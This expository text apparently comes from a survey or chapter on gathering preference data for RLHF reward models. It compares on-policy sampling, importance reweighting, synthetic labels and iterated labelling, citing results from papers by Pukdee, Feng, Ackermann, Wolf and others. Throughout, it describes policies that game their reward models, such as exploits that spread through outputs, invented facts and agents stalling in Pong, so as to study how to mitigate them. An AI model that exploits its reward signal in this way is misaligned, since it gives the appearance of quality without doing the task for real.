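A labelling budget has to cover judgments as well as pairs. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of 8 takes 7 pairwise comparisons, and each could serve as a training pair. The advantage of large N therefore depends on whether people can pick the best of a group at a glance, as they might with images, or whether a model selects it instead.

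The margin between two responses also depends on how many base responses fall between them in quality, so a developer can widen the margins that matter by changing which responses enter the pool. For a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues got the clearest improvement by adding more low-scoring responses. Adding more high-scoring responses reduced accuracy substantially on that dataset, and also reduced it on grade-school mathematics and general instructions.

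This does not necessarily contradict Zhang's advice to concentrate on the top, because the two studies measure different things. Pukdee's tests measure whether a reward model can separate harmful from acceptable answers, or wrong solutions from right ones. A strong optimizer needs correct rankings among the few highest-scoring responses. Pukdee and colleagues did not optimize a policy against their reward models, and they leave open how N affects optimization.

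### Sampling around the current policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the policy's training objective instead of the reward model's accuracy. It looks for the pairs on which reducing the comparison loss also raises gold reward minus the KL penalty. Its main setting is DPO, where the policy and the reward model share parameters.

For two responses a and b, let Δr be the difference between their learned rewards and Δr* the difference between their gold rewards. Let D be the gradient of Δr, the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. The direction that most improves the true objective is proportional to the average of

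(Δr* − Δr) · D

over pairs from the current policy. Training on labelled pairs moves the parameters along the average of

[σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr)] · D

over whichever pairs the developer chose. The difference lies in the sigmoid σ. For small errors, σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr) is about σ′(Δr) · (Δr* − Δr), where σ′ is the sigmoid's slope. That slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3. An error of a given size therefore has about 5.5 times less influence on training when the reward model already scores the two responses 3 points apart.

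Sampling can cancel this effect by drawing each pair more often in proportion to 1/σ′(Δr), which can be written as

1/σ′(Δr) = 2 + e^Δr + e^(−Δr).

The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy. The term e^Δr equals e^r(a) · e^(−r(b)), which corresponds to drawing a from a version of the policy that favors high scores and b from a version that favors low scores. The last term swaps a and b. A mixture of ordinary pairs and these contrasting pairs, with a suitable weight for each prompt, therefore makes the two directions agree up to a discrepancy at most proportional to the average squared error in Δr. This discrepancy is small for a nearly correct reward model but may be large once an optimizer has found a serious flaw.

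In practice, Feng and colleagues draw half of the pairs normally. For the other half, they combine the next-token scores h of the current policy with those of the reference policy, which is the fine-tuned model before DPO. They sample the high-scoring response from (1 + β)h − βh_ref, slightly beyond the current policy, and the low-scoring one from (1 − β)h + βh_ref, slightly back toward the reference policy. With β = 0.1, both stay close to the current policy. On average, generating a pair takes three forward passes per token instead of two, and each pair still needs only one judgment.

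In their analysis, a label also contributes most when the two responses are so close in quality that the answer is uncertain, but affect the parameters differently. West-of-N does the opposite and picks responses that are far apart in quality. The approaches differ because a human judgment on a close pair adds information, while a model labelling its own close pairs mostly repeats its errors.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a public reward model in place of human labelers. The table shows results from the second round of an iterative DPO run. All methods started from the same policy, and the best-of-8 method chose its pairs using the policy's own DPO reward.

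| Source of each pair | Gold reward | KL (nats) | Reward − 0.1 · KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 from the current policy | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One current, one reference response | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling. When Feng and colleagues collected new pairs at every training step, PILAF's reward was only slightly higher than ordinary sampling's (−4.88 against −4.96), but its KL divergence was lower (15.4 nats against 21.5). It also did better when training began from a policy that had overfitted a fixed off-policy dataset.

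These experiments compare policies trained with DPO, so they don't show whether a separate reward model trained on PILAF pairs would be harder to exploit. Feng and colleagues extend the argument to PPO by assuming that RL reaches its exact solution, but they report no PPO experiments.

### The optimizer's own output or a broader set?

To match a reward model to best-of-n, a developer would label pairs in which each response won a best-of-n search. The next table compares these pairs with the other designs, assuming that each selection picks the truly best response.

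| Pair | Both in the top tenth | One in the top tenth, one in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Two random draws | 1% | 10% |
| Best of 8 and a separate draw | 6% | 29% |
| Best and worst of 8 | almost 0% | 57% |
| Two best-of-8 winners | 32% | 0.4% |
| Two best-of-64 winners | 99.8% | almost 0% |

Of these designs, only pairing winners with each other produces many of the comparisons that matter most in Zhang's theorem. Pairing the best response with the worst, which worked well in West-of-N, produces almost none, so its benefit must come from teaching the reward model to separate good responses from bad ones more reliably.

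The case for matching is stronger in real searches because they select by proxy score. In the earlier example, a flaw occurs in 1% of base responses and earns the top score. About half of the pairs drawn from best-of-64 winners would compare a flawed response with a sound one, versus 2% of random pairs. Labeling the optimizer's own output would therefore give about 25 times as many of these comparisons for the same budget.

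But pairs of winners alone are not enough. In best-of-64, the reward model scores all 64 candidates, most of them ordinary, and a single ordinary response with too high a score can win. An RL run that restarts from the base policy also begins with ordinary responses. A reward model trained only on comparisons between excellent responses has no examples of how they rank against ordinary ones.

These arguments favor labelling a mixture of the optimizer's own output and a broader set of responses, in proportions that depend on the optimizer's strength. On the percentile scale used earlier, the top tenth of responses by proxy score has 15% of the weight under RL with β = 1, 63% with β = 0.1, and 99.9% under best-of-64. There is little reason to depart from ordinary base-policy pairs when the policy is lightly optimized, but best-of-64 justifies spending much of the labelling budget on the responses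 it selects. None of the four studies varied these proportions under a fixed budget.

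## Can old labels be reweighted to fit the new policy?

Collecting new labels every time the policy changes is slow and expensive. Importance weighting is a cheaper alternative that reuses the old labelled pairs, giving more weight in the reward model's loss to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate.

In the earlier length example, a straight line predicting quality from length was flat when fitted to answers spread evenly from 0 to 400 words. Suppose the policy now writes only answers of 200 to 400 words. Giving the old answers in that range a weight of 2 and shorter ones a weight of 0 produces the same falling line as labeling the policy's own answers would.

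### The correction, step by step

Ackermann and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). It is their remedy for the inconsistency they found in standard RLHF, and it has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the base policy, label them, and train a first reward model in the usual way.
2. Run RL against this reward model for a fixed number of samples, 100,000 in the main experiments, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.
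3. Compute a weight for every old pair under the current policy, and train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. Continue RL against the new reward model, now with a penalty for moving away from the policy that began this stage. Then return to step 3.

The weight of a pair is the product of two density ratios:

w = [π(y₁|x) / π_base(y₁|x)] · [π(y₂|x) / π_base(y₂|x)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the base policy to write one response in a pair and half as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The probabilities of the prompt and the judge's choice are the same under both policies, so they cancel.

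Step 4 measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the base policy because the reweighted model should be most accurate around the current policy. The researchers also reset PPO's value network and the optimizer's state at each new stage, since both had adapted to the old scores. In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, but this would take far too much computation.

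They proved a bound on the error of the reweighted model. With N pairs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model class can fit random noise on N pairs. Both terms shrink as N grows, usually in proportion to 1/√N, so if W increases tenfold, keeping them the same size requires about a hundred times as many pairs.

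The main experiments used 278,496 pairs. At 95% confidence, the second term alone reaches C when W is about 194. The bound then guarantees nothing, because no loss can exceed C. A pair has that weight if both responses in it have become 14 times as likely under the policy, which is a small change for RL.

### Why raw weights fail

The bound covers the worst case. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a better guide to typical performance. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Because density ratios average 1, it is roughly N divided by the average squared ratio, and that average is the coverage coefficient from the earlier discussion of regret.

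If the logarithm of the density ratio is normally distributed over base-policy responses with variance s², its mean must be −s²/2 for the ratio to average 1. The policy's KL divergence is then s²/2, and the average squared ratio is e^(s²), or e^(2·KL). At a KL of 5 nats, this is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 100,000 single responses carry about as much information as five.

For pairs, the two averages multiply to give e²⁰, so 100,000 pairs are equivalent to 0.0002 of a pair. A value so far below one means the dataset probably lacks the pairs that matter most. In this example, half of the current policy's pairs have weights above e¹⁰, but only about 4 in a million base-policy pairs do, so a dataset of 100,000 contains 0.4 of them on average.

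| Policy | KL (nats) | Worth of 100,000 responses | Worth of 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 23,400 | 5,500 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 3,100 | 96 |
| RL, normal log ratios | 1.0 | 13,500 | 1,800 |
| RL, normal log ratios | 3.2 | 175 | 0.3 |
| RL, normal log ratios | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.0002 |

Reweighting is much more practical for best-of-n than for RL, because best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely. The weights are also easier to compute. Each weight is n·Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of base responses that score lower, so a developer doesn't need the probability of any response. Ackermann and colleagues applied their method only to RL.

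Weights also depend on wording that has no bearing on quality. In an earlier example, training made every answer open with a phrase that the base policy used in 1% of its answers. The correct weight is 100 for responses with the phrase and 0 for all others. Of 100,000 labelled pairs, only about 10 have the phrase in both responses. Reweighting discards the rest, even though their labels are as informative as before.

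### Flattened and relative weights

The RL runs in these experiments moved tens of nats from the base policy, so raw weights could not be used. The researchers combined two standard ways of making weights less extreme.

Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. The weights are unchanged at η = 1 and all equal at η = 0. For pairs at a KL divergence of 5 nats from the base policy, with normal log ratios, 100,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 670 at η = 0.5 and 82,000 at η = 0.1. Flattening also introduces bias, because the weighted data represent a policy between the base policy and the current one. That policy's KL divergence from the base policy is η² times the original, or 1.25 nats at η = 0.5 and 0.05 nats at η = 0.1.

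Relative weighting divides by a mixture of the old and new distributions instead of the old one alone. A raw weight w becomes w / (α + (1 − α)w), where α is the old distribution's share of the mixture. The result cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 for α = 0.9.

In all their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues applied relative weighting with α = 0.9 and then flattened the result with η = 0.001:

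[w / (0.9 + 0.1w)]^0.001.

No pair can then have a weight above 10^0.001, or 1.0023, and a pair with a raw weight of one in a million still gets 0.986. If the policy has moved 40 nats and log ratios are normal, the final weights cluster around 0.92 and vary by about 1%. Only that variation can have an effect, because multiplying every weight by the same factor does not change which reward model fits best. The weighting loses as much information as discarding about 45 of the 278,496 pairs. The weighted data represent a policy 0.00004 nats from the base policy.

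According to the paper's appendix, the combination is redundant, and there was no noticeable difference between α = 0.9 and α = 1. The appendix also describes η = 0.001 as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token-level density ratios for responses of 106 tokens. But the geometric mean corresponds to an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, so the weights in the experiments were about nine times flatter than that on a logarithmic scale. The guarantee that the reweighted model converges to the best one for the current policy holds for raw weights, so it does not cover these experiments.

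### Results with raw and flattened weights

Ackermann and colleagues used raw weights only in a toy problem, where each "response" was a point in a plane and the true reward had many peaks. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the whole reward surface. As PPO proceeded, the model's accuracy on the policy's current samples fell, and true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with raw weights after every 200,000 samples restored the accuracy, and the policy came close to the optimum after three stages. The conditions were ideal for reweighting because the model was clearly misspecified and the responses were two-dimensional and well covered by the initial policy.

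In the language model experiments, they replaced human judges with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They tested the method on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task, and on short instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for training chatbots. The table shows how often the gold model scored a policy's answer above the reference answer.

| Task and policy | Base | DPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
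|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

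The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM, so its 10.7-point gain is unlikely to be noise. The other rows are single runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably due largely to a poor baseline, since PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) later reached 68.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy by using GRPO and tuning the KL penalty.

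The gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, both labelling the training pairs and judging the results. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two-stage OCRM 62.9% and three-stage OCRM 70.4%. In a single longer run with the gold model, the win rate reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five. The extra time is modest, at 653 minutes for three stages against 549 for PPO with the same number of samples.

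### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

OCRM changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately, with one run each, using Pythia 1B on TL;DR.

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, value network and optimizer state reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO, KL penalty moved to the latest policy | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
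| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL penalty's reference point without changing the reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. Two-stage OCRM gained 9.0 points over PPO, and three-stage OCRM gained 12.1. That leaves 1.1 or 4.2 points for the rest of OCRM, depending on which version had as much training as the run with the moved penalty. Win rates in the three-run experiment had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, so a difference of 1.1 points between single runs means little, and even 4.2 points could be partly noise.

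The remainder also includes the effect of retraining the reward model, not only of reweighting its data. A second reward model trained on the same pairs can make different mistakes from the first, for instance because its output layer starts from different random values or the examples come in a different order. A policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes then stops earning reward for some of them. Retraining the reward model at each stage with equal weights, and keeping everything else the same, would isolate the effect of the weights, but the paper reports no such run.

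It does report results for different exponents, which serve a similar purpose. If the weights caused the gain, stronger weighting should change the result in some regular way. With α = 1 and two stages, the win rate was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. The weights vary about thirty times as much at η = 0.03 as at η = 0.001, yet the results show no trend.

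Stage length mattered more. Retraining after every 10,000 samples worked much worse than after every 100,000, although frequent retraining should help if the main problem is that the reward model lags behind the policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network needs time to recover after each reset. The method also kept its advantage over PPO with smaller sets of preference pairs, where strongly unequal weights should have made the reward model unstable.

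The 2026 follow-up makes the case against the weights stronger, because it never retrains the reward model. It moves the KL penalty to the current policy every 200 steps of GRPO, a technique known as reference resets, and its appendix identifies this with the earlier ablation. On TL;DR, with the same gold model and a tuned penalty in both conditions, Ackermann and colleagues found these win rates:

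| Policy | Fixed KL reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The 78.1% for Pythia 1B is higher than the 73.6% that OCRM reached in three stages, though the RL algorithm, tuning and length of training differ. On AlpacaFarm, where OCRM also gained little, resets changed the win rate by +0.5, −0.5 and −3.6 points for three sizes of Qwen. Longer stages worked better, as they had for OCRM.

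The weights are so close to equal that reweighting can explain almost none of OCRM's gain. Most of the gain seems to come from moving the KL penalty, and replacing the reward model may account for up to about 4 points. The language-model experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether matching a reward model's data to the current policy makes the reward model more robust.

### Why moving the penalty helps

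In theory, moving the penalty should be no different from weakening it. If each stage reaches the exact RL solution, the policy after k stages is

π_k ∝ π_base · exp(k·r/β),

which is also the solution of a single stage with the coefficient β/k. But weaker penalties did not match the results in either paper. The follow-up compared β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without them at the point where theory makes them equivalent. Proxy reward was similar, but gold reward was considerably higher with resets. Keeping the base policy as the reference and lowering β from stage to stage helped, though not as much.

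Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the flatness of the solution. Late in each stage, the policy's gradient became small, so small changes to its weights hardly changed the proxy reward. At the same time, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell, even though the reward model had not changed. The policy had apparently moved toward responses that the reward model scored more accurately.

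This addresses the mismatch by steering the policy toward responses that suit the reward model, instead of training the reward model to suit the policy. The researchers then penalized large gradients directly. With a strong enough penalty, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell below its value at the start of RL. Their proof assumes continuous responses and a normally distributed policy, and they warn that a policy could also settle in a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

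### Weights without the source's probabilities

A density ratio requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it. Many public preference datasets mix responses from several models, and the companies behind some of those models do not disclose these probabilities. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a method Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed for DPO, avoids the problem by leaving out this probability, which is the ratio's denominator. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the probabilities of both responses under the current policy.

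Zhou and colleagues justify this by supposing that pairs are sampled from the current policy and kept only if they also appear in the labelled dataset. Each labelled pair would turn up in proportion to the product of the probabilities of its two responses, so weighting by that product imitates on-policy data. But they count every labelled pair once, without accounting for how it got into the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the correction is exact only if the source generated all responses equally often.

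Suppose a dataset contains 100 responses from a source that writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time. If the policy is identical to the source, the correct weights are all 1. Weighting by the policy's probabilities instead gives A a total weight of 90 × 0.9 = 81 and B a total of 10 × 0.1 = 1, which cuts B's share from 10% to about 1%. If the policy now writes A and B equally often, the totals are 45 and 5, so the weighted data keep the source's 9-to-1 ratio.

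In practice, WPO takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is like flattening with an exponent of one over the response's length. It then adjusts for the model's confidence at each token to bring the weights of the policy's own responses closer to 1. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 63,000 pairs written by other models and measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Averaged over five runs, WPO raised the win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-Instruct. Without the confidence adjustment, the Mistral model reached 22.0%.

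Weighting each pair by the rejected response's probability alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the preferred response's probability alone was usually worse than plain DPO. If the weights worked by correcting for distribution shift, both probabilities should matter. A likelier explanation is that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which helps little when the policy would never write them. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO changes how much each pair contributes but keeps DPO's objective, which depends only on the margin between the two responses. Training a separate reward model doesn't lower the policy's probabilities in this way, so the result may not carry over.

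Ackermann and colleagues tested the version of WPO without the confidence adjustment. It beat DPO in three of the six combinations of task and policy, by at most 3.3 points, and lost in the other three, by at most 3.1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even with their weights, training on other models' responses can work less well than training on the policy's own.

### Labels from agreement among samples

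*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) retrains the reward model using the current policy's responses, without having people label them. After an ordinary round of RLHF, the policy generates ten responses to each prompt. In the better of the method's two versions, a language model groups these responses by meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method takes its highest-scoring member as the preferred response and a random response from another group as the rejected one. It adds these synthetic pairs to the human data, retrains the reward model, and then trains a new policy from the base policy. The other version trains the reward model to represent two responses to the same prompt similarly, without creating any labels.

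On AlpacaFarm, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the synthetic labels raised the win rate from PPO's 46.8% to 50.2%. When people supplied the labels and the judgments, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Neither gain is much larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.5 points for the test's 805 instructions if the results are independent. Ackermann and colleagues, who had to write their own implementation, found that the method did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, its win rate averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs.

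Unlike reweighting, this method can show the reward model responses that the base policy never wrote. It labels responses on the assumption that the most common meaning is the best one. That is plausible for factual questions, but an optimized policy may repeat the same exploit in most of its responses. If seven of ten answers contain the same invented fact, those seven form the largest group, and the synthetic labels train the reward model to prefer them.

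### Combining weights with predictions

Statisticians often reduce the harm from extreme weights with doubly robust estimation. To estimate the average quality of the new policy's responses, they start with a model g that predicts quality, and add a weighted correction from the old labelled data:

average of g(y) over new responses + average of [π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] · [label − g(y)] over old responses.

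The estimate is correct if either g or the density ratios are correct. If g is correct, the second average is zero whatever the weights are. If the density ratios are correct, the second average cancels any bias in g, by the change of measure introduced earlier. Because the weights multiply only the prediction errors, a good g also limits the error that an extreme weight can add.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to learning a policy from preferences. The method tolerates errors in the assumed reference policy, which would help when the source of the data is uncertain. But it doesn't assume a reward function, so it doesn't produce a more robust reward model for best-of-n or PPO to optimize.

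### Responses that nobody sampled

Even perfect density ratios can only change how much each already labelled response counts. In the length example, if all training answers had been under 200 words, no reweighting could have shown that quality falls beyond that length.

The same limit applies to rare flaws in large datasets. The TL;DR experiments used 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 responses. If one base-policy response in a million has a certain flaw, there is a 57% chance that the dataset contains no example of it. If RL later raises the flaw's frequency to one response in ten, the correct density ratio for a flawed response is 100,000, but the dataset probably has no such response to reweight. If it does contain one, that single comparison dominates what the reward model learns about the flaw, even if the judge labeled it incorrectly.

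## What do fresh labels on the current policy buy?

Reweighting can't teach a reward model about responses that nobody sampled. To do that, a developer has to sample the current policy, have people compare its responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Iterated RLHF repeats this cycle for several rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production RLHF is rarely a single pass, because developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models.

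### What early projects observed

The practice began with game-playing agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long, and kept collecting comparisons while the agents learned. Collecting all the comparisons at the start instead gave poor results. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played very long volleys. These results probably overstate the benefit of fresh labels for language models, because the early clips came from untrained agents, whereas a base policy already writes readable answers.

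*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online labelling on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. In the offline condition, people labelled only the original model's text. In the online condition, they also labelled the current policy's text during PPO, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far.

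The benefit depended on the task. With 5,000 labels for continuing stories, the two conditions worked about equally well: judges preferred the online policy 50% of the time for the cheerful style and 52% for the vivid style. With 60,000 labels for summarization, they preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) These were single training runs, and such runs were noisy. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained with 60,000 online labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

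*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward models' predictions of human preference were less well calibrated at high scores. The team also trained two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons and optimized policies against one of them. The two models agreed early in training, but later the other model gave the policies lower scores than the one being optimized against.

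They blamed both problems on a shortage of high-scoring responses in the training data. To fix this, they collected comparisons of responses from their best RLHF policies, added these to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Because RL makes a policy's output less varied, they sampled from several saved versions at once.

Meta used a similar cycle for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons of the latest models' responses, because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on responses unlike its training data. They report no run with a frozen reward model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

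None of these language-model projects matched the reward model's data exactly to the latest policy. The Llama 2 team saw no harm from public datasets of other models' responses, so it kept them and suggested that they might help prevent reward hacking. The formal version of online RLHF in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fits each new reward model to all the pairs collected so far.

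### The predicted gain from four rounds

Gao and colleagues used their scaling law for RL to predict the benefit of iteration. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d, the square root of its KL divergence from the base policy, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. One round gains

(d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)],

so k rounds gain

d · (α − β log d + β log k).

Iteration adds β·d·log k to gold reward compared with a single round over the same distance. For k = 4, this is 1.39·β·d.

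A single round's gold reward peaks at a distance d, where it equals β·d. Splitting that distance equally among four rounds would therefore give 2.39 times as much. If the single round peaks at 64 nats, d is 8, and each of the four rounds covers a distance of 2, ending 4 nats from where it began. If each round instead continued to its own peak, the four would together gain four times as much as one, but the final policy would be 1,024 nats from the base policy.

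The prediction rests on two assumptions. One is that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as reliable around its policy as the first was around the base policy. That may be too optimistic, because better responses are apparently harder to tell apart. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues, trained on all their data, was 74% accurate on responses from their early models, 70% on responses chosen by rejection sampling and 67% on responses from RLHF policies.

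The other assumption is that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based this on how KL grew in their PPO runs. If successive rounds moved the policy in unrelated directions, the KL divergences would add up instead of the distances, and four rounds of 4 nats would end at about 16 nats rather than 64.

The formula can't hold for every k, because it predicts unlimited gains as rounds get shorter and more numerous. It also leaves the α term unchanged, so fresh labels would not reduce the losses that term captures, such as those from selecting for random noise in the scores. Gao and colleagues left multi-round experiments to future work.

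### Four rounds in simulation

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports such an experiment. The policy was Pythia-410M, fine-tuned on demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better one, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

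Overoptimization decreased from round to round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed once KL exceeded about 200 nats and fell below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round started from the base policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed, but for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds.

The log k formula predicts diminishing gains for a fixed total distance, with the second round adding 0.69·β·d, the third 0.41·β·d and the fourth 0.29·β·d. But the experiment doesn't test the formula directly, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, and the most successful runs here restarted from the base policy every time.

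Every method still showed some overoptimization after four rounds. Average scores showed only part of it, so Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again at high KL.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model may never converge. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem on feedback loops between a model and its training data, which guarantees convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO generally violates this condition, since a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

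### Latest labels or all labels?

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels, restarting from the base policy in every round. The table describes the fourth round.

| Reward model's training data | Pairs | Pairs from the latest policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
| Equal sample of all rounds | 1,000 | About 250 | Slightly better than latest only |
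| All rounds together | 4,000 | 1,000 | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

The same order had already appeared in the second round, so matching the training data exactly to the latest policy was not the best approach in this setting.

The equal sample helps separate the effect of broader data from that of more data. It is the same size as the latest round, but about three-quarters of its pairs are older. Gold reward was slightly higher than with the latest round alone, so the older pairs were at least as useful as the fresh pairs they replaced. Using all the pairs keeps the same mixture of sources but quadruples the quantity, and this produced a larger gain, so most of the advantage of pooling here seems to come from having more data.

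That conclusion may not hold for larger datasets. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If a similar threshold applies here, both 1,000-pair datasets fall below it and the pooled dataset lies above it, which would exaggerate the benefit of more data.

Bai and colleagues tested breadth at a larger scale, with 52-billion-parameter models. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models, and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early models, rejection sampling and RLHF policies. Human judges clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, and the amount of data can't explain why, since it was equal. However, each RL run took some of its prompts from its own reward model's comparisons, so the two policies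 also trained on partly different prompts.

Of the experiments described so far, the latest-only runs are the closest to a direct test of matching under RL. The round-one reward model was trained on 1,000 pairs written by the base policy, and the round-four model on 1,000 pairs written by a policy already optimized with PPO. Both reward models started from the same weights, and PPO restarted from the same base policy each time. The round-four model held up much better at high KL.

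This supports Nakano's suggestion, with three caveats. The latest-only condition had four seeds instead of eight. Reaching round four took 4,000 labels, though the final reward model used only 1,000 of them. And without a best-of-n comparison, we can't tell whether the PPO responses were better training data for PPO in particular or for any optimizer.

### Why restart from the base policy?

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for each round's policy: the base policy, the previous round's final policy, and a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Starting each round from the base policy was the most robust.

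Continuing directly was the worst choice. After the policy overoptimized in the second round, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging the weights led to steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but the most overoptimized runs didn't recover.

A new reward model can stop rewarding an exploit, but the policy has already learned to produce it. RL can reinforce a better response only if the policy sometimes samples one, and long optimization makes its output less varied. Suppose a policy uses an exploit in 9,999 of 10,000 responses. A batch of 256 samples, the number Wolf and colleagues used, would contain only exploit responses about 97% of the time. In those batches, RL would have no better response to reinforce, even with a perfect reward model. Restarting from the base policy restores its variety.

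Restarting the policy also helps explain why old labels stay useful, because each new run begins with responses like those labelled in the first round. The oldest pairs might matter less if the policy continued from where it stopped, but the researchers compared the three data regimes only with restarts.

Restarting each run from the base policy limits how far it can improve, because it must cover the whole distance again. Continuing from the previous policy may also be safer when earlier rounds have not gone too far. Ackermann and colleagues improved their policies by continuing from stage to stage, but one of their experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.3, compared with 0.0001 here.

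### Evidence from larger models

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared methods at the same total number of labels, a control that Wolf's experiment lacked. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, which a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled in place of human judges. The offline method used labels only on the initial policy's responses. The periodic method sampled a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons, retrained its reward model on all the data so far, and restarted the policy from its initial weights. A third method updated its reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons.

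Both methods that used fresh responses did much better than the offline method for the same number of labels, which suggests that iteration does more than enlarge the dataset. The paper's best-known result, matching 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000, came from a fourth method that also chose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain, so it doesn't measure the effect of fresh labels alone.

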